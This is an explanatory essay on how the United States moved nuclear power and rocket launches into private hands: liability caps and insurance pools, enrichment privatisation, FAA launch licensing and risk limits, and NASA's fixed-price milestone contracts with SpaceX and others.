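Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other American industry, but a bad accident could cost far more. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. General Electric told Congress that year that without a government guarantee it would stop work on a large station it was building in Illinois. The head of Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, said his company would finish its plant but not load the fuel without one.

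Before 1957 the law put the risk on companies, since anyone borrowing fuel under the 1954 Act had to protect the government against claims. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government instead promised up to $500 million on top of $60 million of private cover, and the liability of the reactor's owner and suppliers was capped at the combined $560 million. Walker and Wellock write that Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, because he did not want to give industry unlimited support. Congress could vote more money after an accident, but it did not have to. It copied the Act's approach for private rocket launches in 1988.

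This guarantee was meant to be temporary. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with a pool to which all reactor owners contribute after an accident, and by 1982 the pool had fully replaced it for large reactors. Each site must now buy $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million before 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). If damage to the public exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to $158.0 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, the Service puts the combined coverage at $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a possible 5% surcharge.

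Suppose an accident contaminates a town and the valid claims add up to $1 billion:

| Who bears the loss | 1957 rules | Present rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Private insurers of the reactor | $60 million | $500 million |
| Federal government | $500 million | nothing |
| Owners of all large reactors | nothing | $500 million |
| Victims, unless Congress votes more | $440 million | nothing |

Under the present rules, each of the 95 reactors would owe about $5.3 million, and a family with a $200,000 claim should be paid in full. In 1957 the money available would have covered 56% of total claims, so the family would have received $112,000 if the money had been divided in proportion to claims. An accident costing $40 billion would still exhaust the present pool, and the family would again depend on Congress. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has been several times what the American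 pool could pay.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the limit on liability with helping to attract private investment. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners do not pay to insure against the worst accidents and so have less reason to prevent them. It is a subsidy, but without it a utility would go bankrupt long before it had paid $15 billion, so unlimited liability would not necessarily compensate more victims. The shared pool also gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, the industry set up its own body to inspect reactors and criticise their managers.

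Three Mile Island is the only American reactor accident to have led to large payments to the public, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. Private insurers paid about $71 million, so the insurance system has never had to cover a very expensive accident. The government has not withdrawn entirely. In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still listed up to $500 million of federal indemnity for power reactors below 100 megawatts, a range that includes some of the small reactors companies now hope to sell.

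### Private fuel and a separate regulator

On 26 August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson signed a law allowing companies to own nuclear fuel. The state kept the enrichment plants, which could also make uranium for bombs. From 1969 a utility could supply its own uranium and pay the Commission to enrich it. From mid-1973 private ownership of fuel for power reactors was compulsory, so utilities had to buy what they had previously borrowed.

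Giving nuclear material to private firms was a security risk even when the government still owned the material. In 1965 the Commission found that more than 90 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, enough for several bombs, was missing from the records of a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, that processed uranium for the Commission. Investigators never established whether the uranium had ended up in waste and pipework or been stolen, possibly for Israel. Factories under direct government control also lost track of material, but at Apollo the Commission had relied on a small firm's records. It tightened its accounting rules afterwards.

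As orders for reactors multiplied, the dual mandate became harder to defend. The Commission separated its regulatory staff from its other staff in 1961 and moved them to another Maryland town two years later, but the same commissioners still oversaw both groups. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Commission was not properly considering the environmental effects of new plants when licensing them. Public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a reactor's core from melting if it loses its normal coolant, then dragged on until 1973 and let critics make their case publicly.

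Congress abolished the Commission in a law that President Gerald Ford signed in October 1974. The following January, 1,970 of its employees went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and 6,320 to an energy research agency, which also took over the weapons work. Buck gives the conflict between promotion and regulation as one cause, but she thinks it mattered more that Congress no longer wanted an agency devoted to a single energy source after the 1973 oil crisis had made every source urgent. Congress separated the two roles 18 years after the Detroit permit, so the scandal alone was evidently not enough to make it do so.

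In 1979 President Jimmy Carter's commission on Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional philosophy survived at the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where many of the regulators had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. More recently Congress has worried that regulation is too restrictive. In 2024 it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make sure that its licensing did not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

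### Selling the enrichment business

The government was still enriching uranium for American utilities in the early 1990s, but its plants were old and used enormous amounts of electricity. European competitors were taking its customers by using centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that need far less power. In 1992 Congress turned the business into a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), and directed it to prepare for a sale. In July 1998 the government sold all the shares to investors. The Treasury received about $1.9 billion from the whole transaction.

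Investors got the customers, the contracts and the right to run the two enrichment plants. The state still owned the plants, which USEC leased, and remained responsible for most of the contamination from decades of government work.

USEC also had a diplomatic role. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium from its weapons and sell it as reactor fuel, with USEC as the American buyer. Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed privatising USEC because of this role. The government wanted as much of the uranium out of Russia as possible, but a private USEC would be buying from a competitor and could often earn more by selling its own product. After the sale, the company and the Russians argued repeatedly over prices. The conflict of interest caused difficulties but did not stop the programme, which finished in 2013 after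 eliminating enough material for about 20,000 warheads.

USEC's business did much worse. The company stopped enriching uranium at its Ohio plant in 2001 and at its Kentucky plant in 2013. It planned to replace them with centrifuges but could not raise the money, and the Department of Energy never gave it the $2 billion loan guarantee it asked for. Demand fell after the Fukushima accident. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy.

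Private ownership was only part of the reason. The government had spent billions of dollars on its own centrifuge plant in Ohio, then cancelled it in 1985 in favour of a laser method that never entered commercial use. A publicly owned USEC would have started with the same obsolete plants, but it could have continued at a loss for strategic reasons if Congress had agreed to pay. The private company did not have that option once it ran out of money.

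The United States government still needs enriched uranium from time to time for weapons and naval reactors, and agreements with other countries usually prevent it from using their technology for military purposes. Civilian utilities also came to depend on foreign enrichment, about a quarter of which came from Russia when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The only large commercial enrichment plant left in the United States, in New Mexico, belonged to Urenco, a company owned by the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities.

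The federal government began paying to rebuild the uranium enrichment industry it had sold in 1998. In 2019 the Department of Energy gave Centrus a contract worth about $115 million to run 16 centrifuges in Ohio, and the company delivered its first fuel from them in 2023. Congress banned most imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with waivers until 2028. In January 2026 the department awarded $2.7 billion for new enrichment over ten years, split equally among a Centrus subsidiary, a start-up called General Matter, and the American arm of Orano, which is mostly owned by the French state. The total is more than the government received from the 1998 sale, though not after adjusting for inflation.

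A government that sells a strategic business can try to write its future needs into the contract, but the US government could not have foreseen Fukushima or the war in Ukraine when it sold USEC. When it needed domestic enrichment again, it no longer had a working business to instruct and had to offer companies money to build one.

### Reactors built and reactors cancelled

Private ownership produced a very large nuclear industry, though far smaller than its planners expected. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a reactor for Oyster Creek because it expected the plant, without any subsidy, to be as cheap as one burning coal. Dozens of orders followed. By the end of 1974, Buck reports, 233 units with a capacity of 232,000 megawatts were running, under construction or on order. The number running peaked at 112 around 1990. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred others, in some cases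 after spending billions. The United States still has more power reactors than any other country, and they produce almost a fifth of its electricity.

Early reactor prices were misleadingly low. General Electric sold Oyster Creek at a fixed price, and it and Westinghouse lost heavily on about a dozen such contracts. After that, utilities paid the real cost. The Congressional Budget Office found that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Together they cost around $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion, and depended on $12 billion of federal loan guarantees.

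Safety turned out much better than cost. No member of the American public is known to have died of radiation from a commercial power reactor. But the record includes one serious meltdown, at Three Mile Island, and it does not show how much licensing, careful owners or sound reactor design each contributed to safety.

France used public ownership. In 1946 it had nationalised most of its electricity industry under a single state company, Électricité de France (EDF). In March 1974, a few months after the oil crisis began, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge nuclear construction programme without a vote in parliament. EDF repeated each reactor design many times, ordering in batches from one manufacturer that adapted an American Westinghouse design. France eventually had 58 of these reactors running at once, most of them built in about 15 years, and they supplied about three quarters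 of its electricity.

The French state could do this because it controlled the only big buyer and could borrow cheaply to fund a plan that lasted through several governments. It also gave voters and local opponents fewer chances to object. France had no fully independent nuclear safety authority until 2006, so it kept something like America's dual mandate for three decades longer.

Costs rose in France too, but much less steeply than in the United States. More recently, EDF has done no better than the Americans. In 2007 it began building a reactor of a new design at Flamanville, in Normandy, which it expected to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor began supplying the grid in December 2024, after costing about €13 billion before interest. The French state owned more than four fifths of EDF for most of that time and bought out the remaining shareholders in 2023.

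### Why construction slowed

Licensing certainly made American nuclear plants more expensive to build. Many new rules in the 1970s arrived when plants were already half built, so builders had to tear out finished work and pay interest on idle reactors. The rules multiplied again after Three Mile Island. Critics of American regulation blame these rules for the rise in construction costs, but a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2020 that safety rules accounted for only part of it. Much of the increase came from engineering, supervision and other indirect costs, and from workers getting less done per hour.

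The timing also suggests economic causes. Orders collapsed after 1974, years before Three Mile Island, and utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Electricity use had been doubling every decade, but it grew far more slowly after the oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed the plants. High interest rates made anything that took ten years to build very expensive. Regulation and economics are hard to separate, because a delay costs more when interest rates are high, and a utility whose demand is growing slowly has little reason to fight for a licence.

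Public ownership is the remaining possible explanation for France's advantage, but it probably mattered less than having one experienced buyer, a standard design and a government willing to keep ordering. American reactors belonged to dozens of utilities, many with little nuclear experience and each wanting its own design, so builders rarely got to reuse what they had learned. In the United States, two public owners also left most of their planned reactors unfinished. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, planned 17 reactors and finished seven, the last in 2016. A public agency in Washington State started five, completed one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest default of its kind in American history.

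## Licensing private rocket launches

Space launch moved from government to private companies more abruptly than nuclear power did. In 1985 most commercial satellites launched from the United States flew on the government's Space Shuttle. By the end of 1989 private companies were launching them under federal licences.

### The end of the state carrier

The Shuttle, a crewed and partly reusable spacecraft, first flew in 1981. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) meant it to replace nearly every other American rocket and expected frequent flights to make each one cheap. NASA charged commercial customers much less than a flight cost. The makers of the older Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets began to wind down production because the government, their main customer, was moving its payloads to the Shuttle. NASA had hoped for about 24 flights a year, but the Shuttle flew only nine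 times in 1985, its busiest year.

Before 1984, private launches were legal, but no single agency could approve them. When a Texas company, Space Services, fired a small rocket from an island off the Texas coast in 1982, it had to get permission from several agencies, and the State Department treated the flight as an export. Congress addressed this problem in the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984, in which it authorized the Department of Transportation to license private launches and directed it to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" them while protecting the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

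Licensing under the Act gave companies a legal route to space, but they found customers only after the government stopped undercutting them with Shuttle launches sold below cost. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A Titan and a Delta rocket failed that spring, and for months the United States could launch almost nothing large. In August President Ronald Reagan took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle, keeping only those that needed its special abilities or mattered to national security or foreign policy. New military orders helped manufacturers revive their production lines, and the first licensed launches followed in 1989.

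In 1998 Congress went further and told federal agencies to buy launches from American companies whenever suitable ones were available. In *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), the White House orders agencies not to compete with commercial carriers unless public safety or national security requires it.

### Why the state answers for private rockets

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also obliges the government to supervise private launches. Article VI makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out, and requires private activities to have the state's "authorization and continuing supervision." This requirement was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies.

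Under the same treaty and the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object must pay for damage the object does to other countries, even if the rocket is privately owned. For damage on the ground, the victims do not have to prove carelessness. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had asked for.

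American law does not fully provide the supervision that Article VI requires. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Transportation Department agency that issues launch licences, regulates launch and reentry but not activity in orbit. Other agencies license radio signals and photography of the Earth. A company that wants to repair satellites or build a private space station may find that no agency clearly has the power to approve its mission. In August 2026 the Commerce Department invited companies to try out a single application for such missions (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, *U.S. Space Dominance*, 2026). Companies may still need separate permission from the existing regulators.

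### Getting a licence

Anyone who launches a rocket into space from the United States needs a licence, and so does an American company that launches from abroad. Rocket Lab, for example, needs one for its flights from New Zealand. Federal agencies that launch for themselves set their own safety rules.

A company first consults the FAA about how it plans to meet the rules, a stage with no time limit. Once the FAA accepts the formal application, it has 180 days to decide, though it can pause this period while it waits for missing information. The safety review is the largest part, and covers the company's safety organisation and its calculations of where a failing rocket might fall. The FAA also asks the Defense and State departments whether the flight or its cargo would harm national security or foreign policy, studies the environmental effects, and sets the amount of insurance the company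 must carry. Finally, the company must agree with air traffic controllers on how much airspace to close and for how long.

The FAA considers the risk to people and property outside the project, not whether the rocket will reach orbit. A company may therefore repeatedly launch rockets that fail, provided that the pieces fall where they are unlikely to hurt anyone.

The expected number of public casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries, may not exceed 0.0001 per launch. The same limit applies separately to a reentry. To calculate the figure, the company multiplies the probability of each possible failure by the average number of people the debris would hurt, then adds up the results. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of failing over a stretch of coast where its debris would hurt 0.004 people on average. That contributes 0.00008. If failures elsewhere add another 0.00003, the total exceeds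 the limit, and the company must choose a safer path or make the rocket more reliable. In addition, no individual member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty.

A low average risk can still include a small chance of a disaster, so the company must also guard against accidents that could hurt many people at once. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), the company can do this by equipping the rocket to end its flight before it strays towards a populated area, showing that even a failure would be expected to hurt very few people, or proving that the vehicle is extremely reliable.

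These limits apply to each flight, and no rule caps the total risk from all flights in a year, so the permitted risk to the public grows with the number of flights. The FAA authorised a record 204 commercial operations in the 2025 financial year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *DOT Issues Proposed Rule to Waive Environmental Regulations for Space Launches* (2026). If every one had run exactly at the limit, the public could expect one casualty in about 49 years. The government expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035, which at the same limit would mean one casualty every year. However, many flights run well below the limit, and the FAA forecasts only about 4,300 operations in total over the next decade.

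### After a failure

When a licensed flight goes wrong, the company must tell the FAA immediately and preserve the evidence. It then leads the investigation under FAA supervision and proposes corrections. It normally cannot fly that vehicle again until the FAA accepts its report or decides that the failure did not threaten the public.

The FAA can be flexible in licensing launches. In January 2025 Starship, a very large rocket that SpaceX was testing, broke up over the Caribbean. Debris fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to divert. The FAA allowed the next test in March, while the investigation was still open, and that Starship also broke up, disrupting hundreds of flights. Nobody was hurt. SpaceX traced the second failure to a different cause, so waiting for the final report on the first might not have prevented it. Before the next flight, the FAA nearly doubled the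 length of the area it kept clear of aircraft.

The FAA can also suspend or revoke a licence and fine a company up to $100,000 for each violation, with each day a violation continues counted as a new one. In 2024 it proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two launches in 2023, a trivial sum for the company. Grounding rockets is a stronger threat. In December 2020 SpaceX launched a Starship prototype after the FAA had refused to waive a limit on public risk. The FAA did not fine the company, but it stopped further tests at the site until SpaceX had investigated its decision to launch.

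### Rules that set a result

Until 2021 the FAA had separate rules for different kinds of vehicle. The rules for single-use rockets were so detailed that new technology made many of them obsolete, and the rules for reusable rockets were too vague for companies to know what they had to do. The FAA replaced them with a single set of rules, called Part 450 after its place in the federal code. The last licences under the old rules were due to expire in March 2026.

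Part 450 is mostly performance-based, meaning it sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The company may follow a government or industry standard, or propose its own method. It can ask for approval in stages, and one licence can cover many flights by the same family of rockets from several sites.

Companies had asked for this flexibility, but many complained about the result. Dave Cavossa, president of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade group, told Congress in 2024 that consultation before an application had become "an endless back-and-forth process" that took some companies years. He put the cost at millions of dollars per mission. The FAA blamed incomplete applications and unfamiliar rules. The Congressional Research Service found that by June 2025 the FAA had issued eight licences under Part 450 and refused one, and that two of the reviews had exceeded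 the 180-day deadline. That is a reasonable record by itself, but the 180 days don't include the consultation, which bothers companies most.

Flexible rules also need a more expert regulator. Judging a new method of calculating risk takes an engineer who understands it, whereas an official with a checklist can verify that a company has used an approved part. The FAA's space office had 158 staff in August 2024 and competed with the companies for experienced people, and training a new employee could take two years. Its industry advisers complained that officials without the expertise to assess a new method asked for far more paperwork. In 2023 William Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, asked Congress to double the office's funding. SpaceX had good reason to ask, because its work took up 80% of the office's overtime, according to an FAA official.

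### Three layers of liability

In 1988 Congress divided the cost of launch accidents between companies and taxpayers, adapting the approach it had used for nuclear reactors. The launch company must first insure against the largest loss the FAA thinks reasonably likely. The law caps the required insurance at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property, or less if insurers will not sell that much at a reasonable price.

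The federal government may then pay up to $1.5 billion above the insurance, adjusted for inflation since 1989, or roughly $4 billion now. Beyond that the company is liable again, without limit, unlike reactor owners, whose liability is capped under the nuclear scheme.

Suppose the FAA required $200 million of insurance for a rocket that then crashes into an American town:

| Who pays | Claims of $1 billion | Claims of $5 billion | Claims of $5 billion, if Congress refuses to pay |
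|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The company's insurers | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Federal government | $800 million | $4 billion | nothing |
| Launch company | nothing | $800 million | $4.8 billion |

The last column matters because federal payment is not automatic. Congress must approve the money, and the government will not pay for a company's wilful misconduct. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, also limits the president's compensation plan for any one accident to $1.5 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Paying the full $4 billion might therefore require further legislation. Without federal money, a small launch company could pay only a fraction of $4.8 billion, and American victims would lose the rest. Foreign victims would be better protected because their governments could claim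 against the United States under the treaties.

The companies involved in a launch also agree not to sue each other, so a customer whose satellite is destroyed has to rely on its own insurance.

Congress has always treated the federal layer as temporary, and has repeatedly renewed it, sometimes for only a year or two. It was due to expire in September 2025, but in December 2024 Congress extended it to cover licences for which companies submit complete applications by 30 September 2028. A lobbyist for aerospace manufacturers said in Satellite News' *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004) that the commercial launch business "would probably wither" without this protection. No claim is known to have reached the federal layer, so the promise has cost taxpayers nothing directly. It is still a subsidy, like the nuclear liability limit, and the FAA determines its size when setting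 the required insurance. In 2018 congressional auditors found that the FAA had not properly examined the probabilities used to calculate that requirement, and their recommendations were still open in June 2025.

### Passengers fly at their own risk

The law protects people under a rocket's path much better than people inside it. In 2004, the year a private company first sent a person into space, Congress created a learning period in which the FAA could not write most safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft, so that companies could try different designs before regulators settled on one approach. Congress set the period at eight years and has extended it repeatedly. The latest extension, in the same bill that renewed the federal liability layer, runs until 1 January 2028.

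Until then, passengers fly under informed consent. The company must tell them in writing about the risks of spaceflight and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers also give up the right to sue the company or the government. The FAA can still set medical and training requirements and regulate the crew, whose mistakes could endanger people on the ground. It may also write a rule about a design or practice that has caused a serious injury, a death or a dangerous near miss.

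The FAA has had one clear opportunity to write new regulations. On 31 October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a small rocket plane built for the tourism company Virgin Galactic, broke up over the California desert during a test. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, had unlocked the movable tail too early. He died, and the pilot was badly injured. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, blamed the builder, Scaled Composites, for failing to consider that a single human error could destroy the vehicle. The board did not recommend new regulations, and the FAA did not write any.

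Companies and the FAA disagree about when the learning period should end. Companies say flights are still too rare and designs too varied for good rules. A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze the technology before it became safer. The FAA said in 2023 that it was ready to regulate, and that the lack of regulation might itself explain why the industry had published so few safety standards. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that studied the question for the government, also recommended letting the period expire. It found no evidence that the period had helped companies develop standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The FAA and RAND have the better argument, because companies have had twenty years to develop standards and have published few. Even if Congress lets the period end in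 2028, the FAA will probably need several years to finish any rules.

### Too few flights to measure safety

By May 2025 American companies had flown 51 licensed or permitted missions with people aboard. Alsbury, the only person to die, was on one of the 36 suborbital flights, which reach space briefly and come straight back. The fatal accident rate was 2.8% for suborbital flights and zero for orbital ones.

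These numbers are too small to show whether private spaceflight is safe. By a standard statistical calculation, one accident in 36 flights is compatible with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 14%. The flights also used quite different vehicles, so one vehicle's record is weak evidence of another's safety. NASA requires spacecraft that carry its astronauts to have an estimated chance of killing the crew of at most 1 in 270. A company would need about 800 consecutive safe flights to demonstrate that rate from its flight record alone. The Shuttle completed 24 missions safely before the *Challenger* accident and lost two crews in 135 flights overall. The private record is too short to tell whether companies do better or worse.

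The public safety record is longer but just as hard to interpret. None of the roughly 1,000 licensed American launches and reentries by late 2025 is known to have killed a bystander. If each had carried the maximum permitted risk, the expected number of casualties would have been only 0.1. Even at ten times that risk, the chance of hurting nobody would have been better than one in three. The clean record is therefore consistent with either good regulation or rather poor regulation of an activity that mostly takes place over the sea.

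### A regulator that also promotes

The FAA must both promote spaceflight and regulate its safety, the same kind of dual mandate that made the Atomic Energy Commission's safety decisions suspect. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote airlines in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, but left its duty to promote spaceflight. Defenders say the tension between the two duties produces balanced rules, and the official who ran the FAA's space office in 2021 argued that the dual mandate let companies innovate without compromising safety. Federal auditors have warned of a potential conflict of interest.

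The investigation of SpaceShipTwo partly supports the critics. The safety board found that the FAA had approved the test flights without noticing that the builder's safety analysis did not meet the rules on human error. Some FAA engineers said their managers had filtered out questions to reduce the burden on the company. The board also blamed pressure to meet a 120-day deadline and confusion about the line between public safety and the safety of the vehicle. The deadline alone might explain the mistakes, so the case does not prove that the dual mandate caused them.

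Since 2025 the government has moved further towards promoting the launch industry. In August of that year President Donald Trump ordered the Transportation Department to amend or rescind parts of Part 450. The order, the White House's *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (2025), also called for a political appointee to head the FAA's space office and for an adviser on deregulation.

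Some of the changes that followed are minor. In November 2026 the FAA proposed letting companies skip a separate casualty calculation if they show that a spacecraft falling naturally from orbit would break into harmless pieces. It estimated that this would save 60 hours of engineering work per application. Another proposal would let a company turn off a rocket's ability to abort during one phase of flight and turn it back on later. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, the US Department of Transportation promises a larger overhaul in 2027.

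Other proposals would remove protections. In July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive requirements under 13 laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act, for launch licences. California and several conservation groups filed comments on the plan, and the environmental lawyer Jan Hasselman called it part of a pattern of deregulating space. *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* (Novelly, 2026) reported that in December the department planned to propose leaving launch company staff out of the calculation of harm from falling debris, which would then cover only the general public. Officials said the changes would not compromise safety.

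Licensing has not given the United States many launch companies to choose from. There were 176 attempts to reach orbit from American sites in 2025, and SpaceX's Falcon 9 made 165 orbital launches that year, according to Ars Technica's *Trump's space transportation policy calls for new spaceport on federal land* (2026). SpaceX is expected to retire the Falcon, and Quilty Space, a market research firm, forecasts a shortfall of around 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030. The FAA can ground a licensed rocket that endangers the public, but it cannot use the licence to make a company keep a rocket in service.

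## Government as customer and co-founder in space

A company with a launch licence still needs money to build the rocket. When the US government has wanted a space service that no company yet offered, it has used two other methods. One is the milestone contract, which pays a company a fixed sum for each result it achieves. NASA used these to get cargo and astronauts to the International Space Station. The other is the chartered company, which the government founds by statute and private investors own. Congress created one in 1962 to run communications satellites.

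### Paying for results

After the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, President George W. Bush decided to retire the Shuttle once the International Space Station was complete. NASA would then need another way to supply the station. In 2005 the agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million for a programme to help companies develop one (Hackler and Wright, 2014, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, NASA's history of the programme). COTS, as it was known, ran from 2006 to 2013.

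NASA had usually bought spacecraft on cost-plus contracts, which reimburse whatever the contractor spends, including overruns, and add a fee. It supervised the design closely and owned the result. Under COTS, each company designed and owned its vehicle, and agreed with NASA on a list of milestones and a price for each. The milestones included design reviews, ground tests, raising private money and, at the end, demonstration flights. If a company missed a milestone, NASA paid nothing for it and could end the agreement. If the work cost more than planned, the company had to cover the difference.

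In August 2006 NASA agreed to pay up to $278 million to SpaceX, then four years old, and up to $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler. Kistler could not raise the private money it had promised, so NASA dropped it in October 2007 after paying it about $32 million. NASA spent most of the remainder on a replacement, Orbital Sciences. It had lost much more on an earlier partnership, spending about $900 million on the X-33, an experimental spaceplane that Lockheed Martin partly funded, before cancelling it in 2001. In that project NASA had backed a single company and several untested technologies at once.

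NASA exceeded its $500 million budget. In 2011 it promised SpaceX and Orbital another $118 million each for extra tests, and it eventually spent about $800 million, according to *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, a 2017 study by Zapata, a NASA cost analyst. SpaceX put in $454 million of its own money and Orbital $590 million. NASA and the state of Virginia, which helped pay for Orbital's launch site, provided 47% of the $1.9 billion total.

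The companies were willing to invest partly because NASA also promised to be their first big customer. In December 2008 it ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. Neither company had flown the rocket it would use. SpaceX was almost out of money and had first reached orbit only three months earlier, with a much smaller rocket. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, later said that without NASA the company would probably be "limping instead of running". SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the International Space Station in May 2012, and Orbital's Cygnus followed in September 2013.

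Each company later lost a cargo flight, Orbital in 2014 and SpaceX in 2015. NASA still paid most of the price of both flights and lost the cargo, so a fixed price did not move all the risk to the companies. But Orbital had promised to deliver 20 tonnes, so while its rocket was grounded it bought rides on another company's Atlas rocket at no extra charge to NASA.

### The evidence on cost

The best-known evidence that this approach saved money comes from a 2010 NASA exercise. Analysts used the NASA-Air Force Cost Model, which estimates the cost of a new vehicle from the weight and type of its parts, the record of past projects, and assumptions about how the builder works. They estimated that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost $3.977 billion if NASA had built it in its traditional way, and $1.695 billion with a more commercial culture. SpaceX reported spending about $300 million on Falcon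 9, plus $90 million on an earlier rocket that contributed to it, and NASA checked and accepted those figures. Advocates of commercial contracting have claimed a tenfold saving ever since.

The analysts then visited SpaceX and found mistakes in their inputs. For example, they had counted some structural weight as electronics, which cost far more per kilogram, and given too little credit for parts that SpaceX had reused or bought off the shelf. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives the corrected results, in which the traditional estimate is almost two thirds lower.

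| NASA's estimates for Falcon 9, in 2010 dollars | Traditional approach | Commercial approach |
|---|---:|---:|
| First estimate, 2010 | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate, 2011 | $1,383 million | $443 million |
| Revised, without fee, programme support and contingency | $900 million | $443 million |

The last row leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and reserve for unexpected costs, which add about $483 million to the revised traditional figure but aren't included in the commercial one. On this basis, the traditional approach costs about twice as much as the commercial one.

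Even the remaining difference comes largely from the analysts' assumptions. They assumed no government oversight, stable requirements and an efficient team for the commercial case, and the opposite for the traditional one, so the model was bound to favour the commercial approach. The stronger evidence is that SpaceX actually built the rocket for about $390 million, close to the lower estimate. NASA did not investigate why. SpaceX credited its small workforce and its habit of making parts itself, since it reckoned that every dollar of work sent to a subcontractor would cost it three to five dollars.

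All these comparisons omit what SpaceX inherited. Its main engine uses a type of fuel injector developed at public expense for the Apollo Moon lander. Dragon's heat shield uses a version of a material NASA invented, and SpaceX launched from existing government sites. A company starting without sixty years of public research would have spent much more. However, a traditional contractor could have drawn on the same research, so the inheritance explains Falcon 9's low cost better than it explains the savings over the traditional alternative. The comparisons also omit investors' losses on companies that failed, such as Kistler.

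Launch prices fell too, but the size of the drop depends on the comparison. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) puts the cost of reaching low orbit at $54,500 per kilogram on the Shuttle and $2,720 on Falcon 9, a twentyfold difference. The Falcon 9 figure is SpaceX's advertised price divided by the rocket's maximum payload, which it can lift only if SpaceX discards the whole rocket. The Shuttle was also unusually expensive. Rockets introduced between 1970 and 2000 averaged $18,500 per kilogram, about seven times the Falcon 9 figure.

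Jones found that the cost of sending cargo to the space station fell only fourfold, because the cargo has to travel in a capsule. Zapata counted the cargo that arrived, which was often much less than the capsules could hold. SpaceX's deliveries cost NASA about $89,000 per kilogram and Orbital's $135,000, against $272,000 for a Shuttle flying twice a year to carry the same amount. If the Shuttle had flown five times a year with its usual load, its cost would have fallen to $96,000 per kilogram, less than Orbital's, but NASA would have had to pay for far more cargo than it had ordered. The milestone programme therefore clearly saved money on the service NASA needed, but by a factor of two or three. The larger multiples compare a list price with the most expensive launcher of its time.

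### SpaceX and Boeing on similar terms

NASA next tried the approach on a harder job, carrying astronauts. After the Shuttle's last flight in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russia's Soyuz, eventually for as much as $90 million each. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX, and both companies agreed to be ready by 2017. NASA wanted two different spacecraft so that it would still have one if the other was delayed or grounded.

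SpaceX was three years late, and one of its capsules exploded in a ground test in 2019, but the company carried its first astronauts in 2020 and had completed 12 crewed missions for NASA by June 2026. Boeing, which received 60% more money and had far more experience, has still not qualified its Starliner capsule for regular flights. A software error kept the first uncrewed Starliner from reaching the station in 2019. In June 2024 Starliner took two astronauts there on a test that NASA had planned to last eight to 14 days. Helium leaked, thrusters failed, and for a time the spacecraft could not fully control its movement as it approached the station. NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts stayed on the station until a SpaceX capsule took them home in March 2025.

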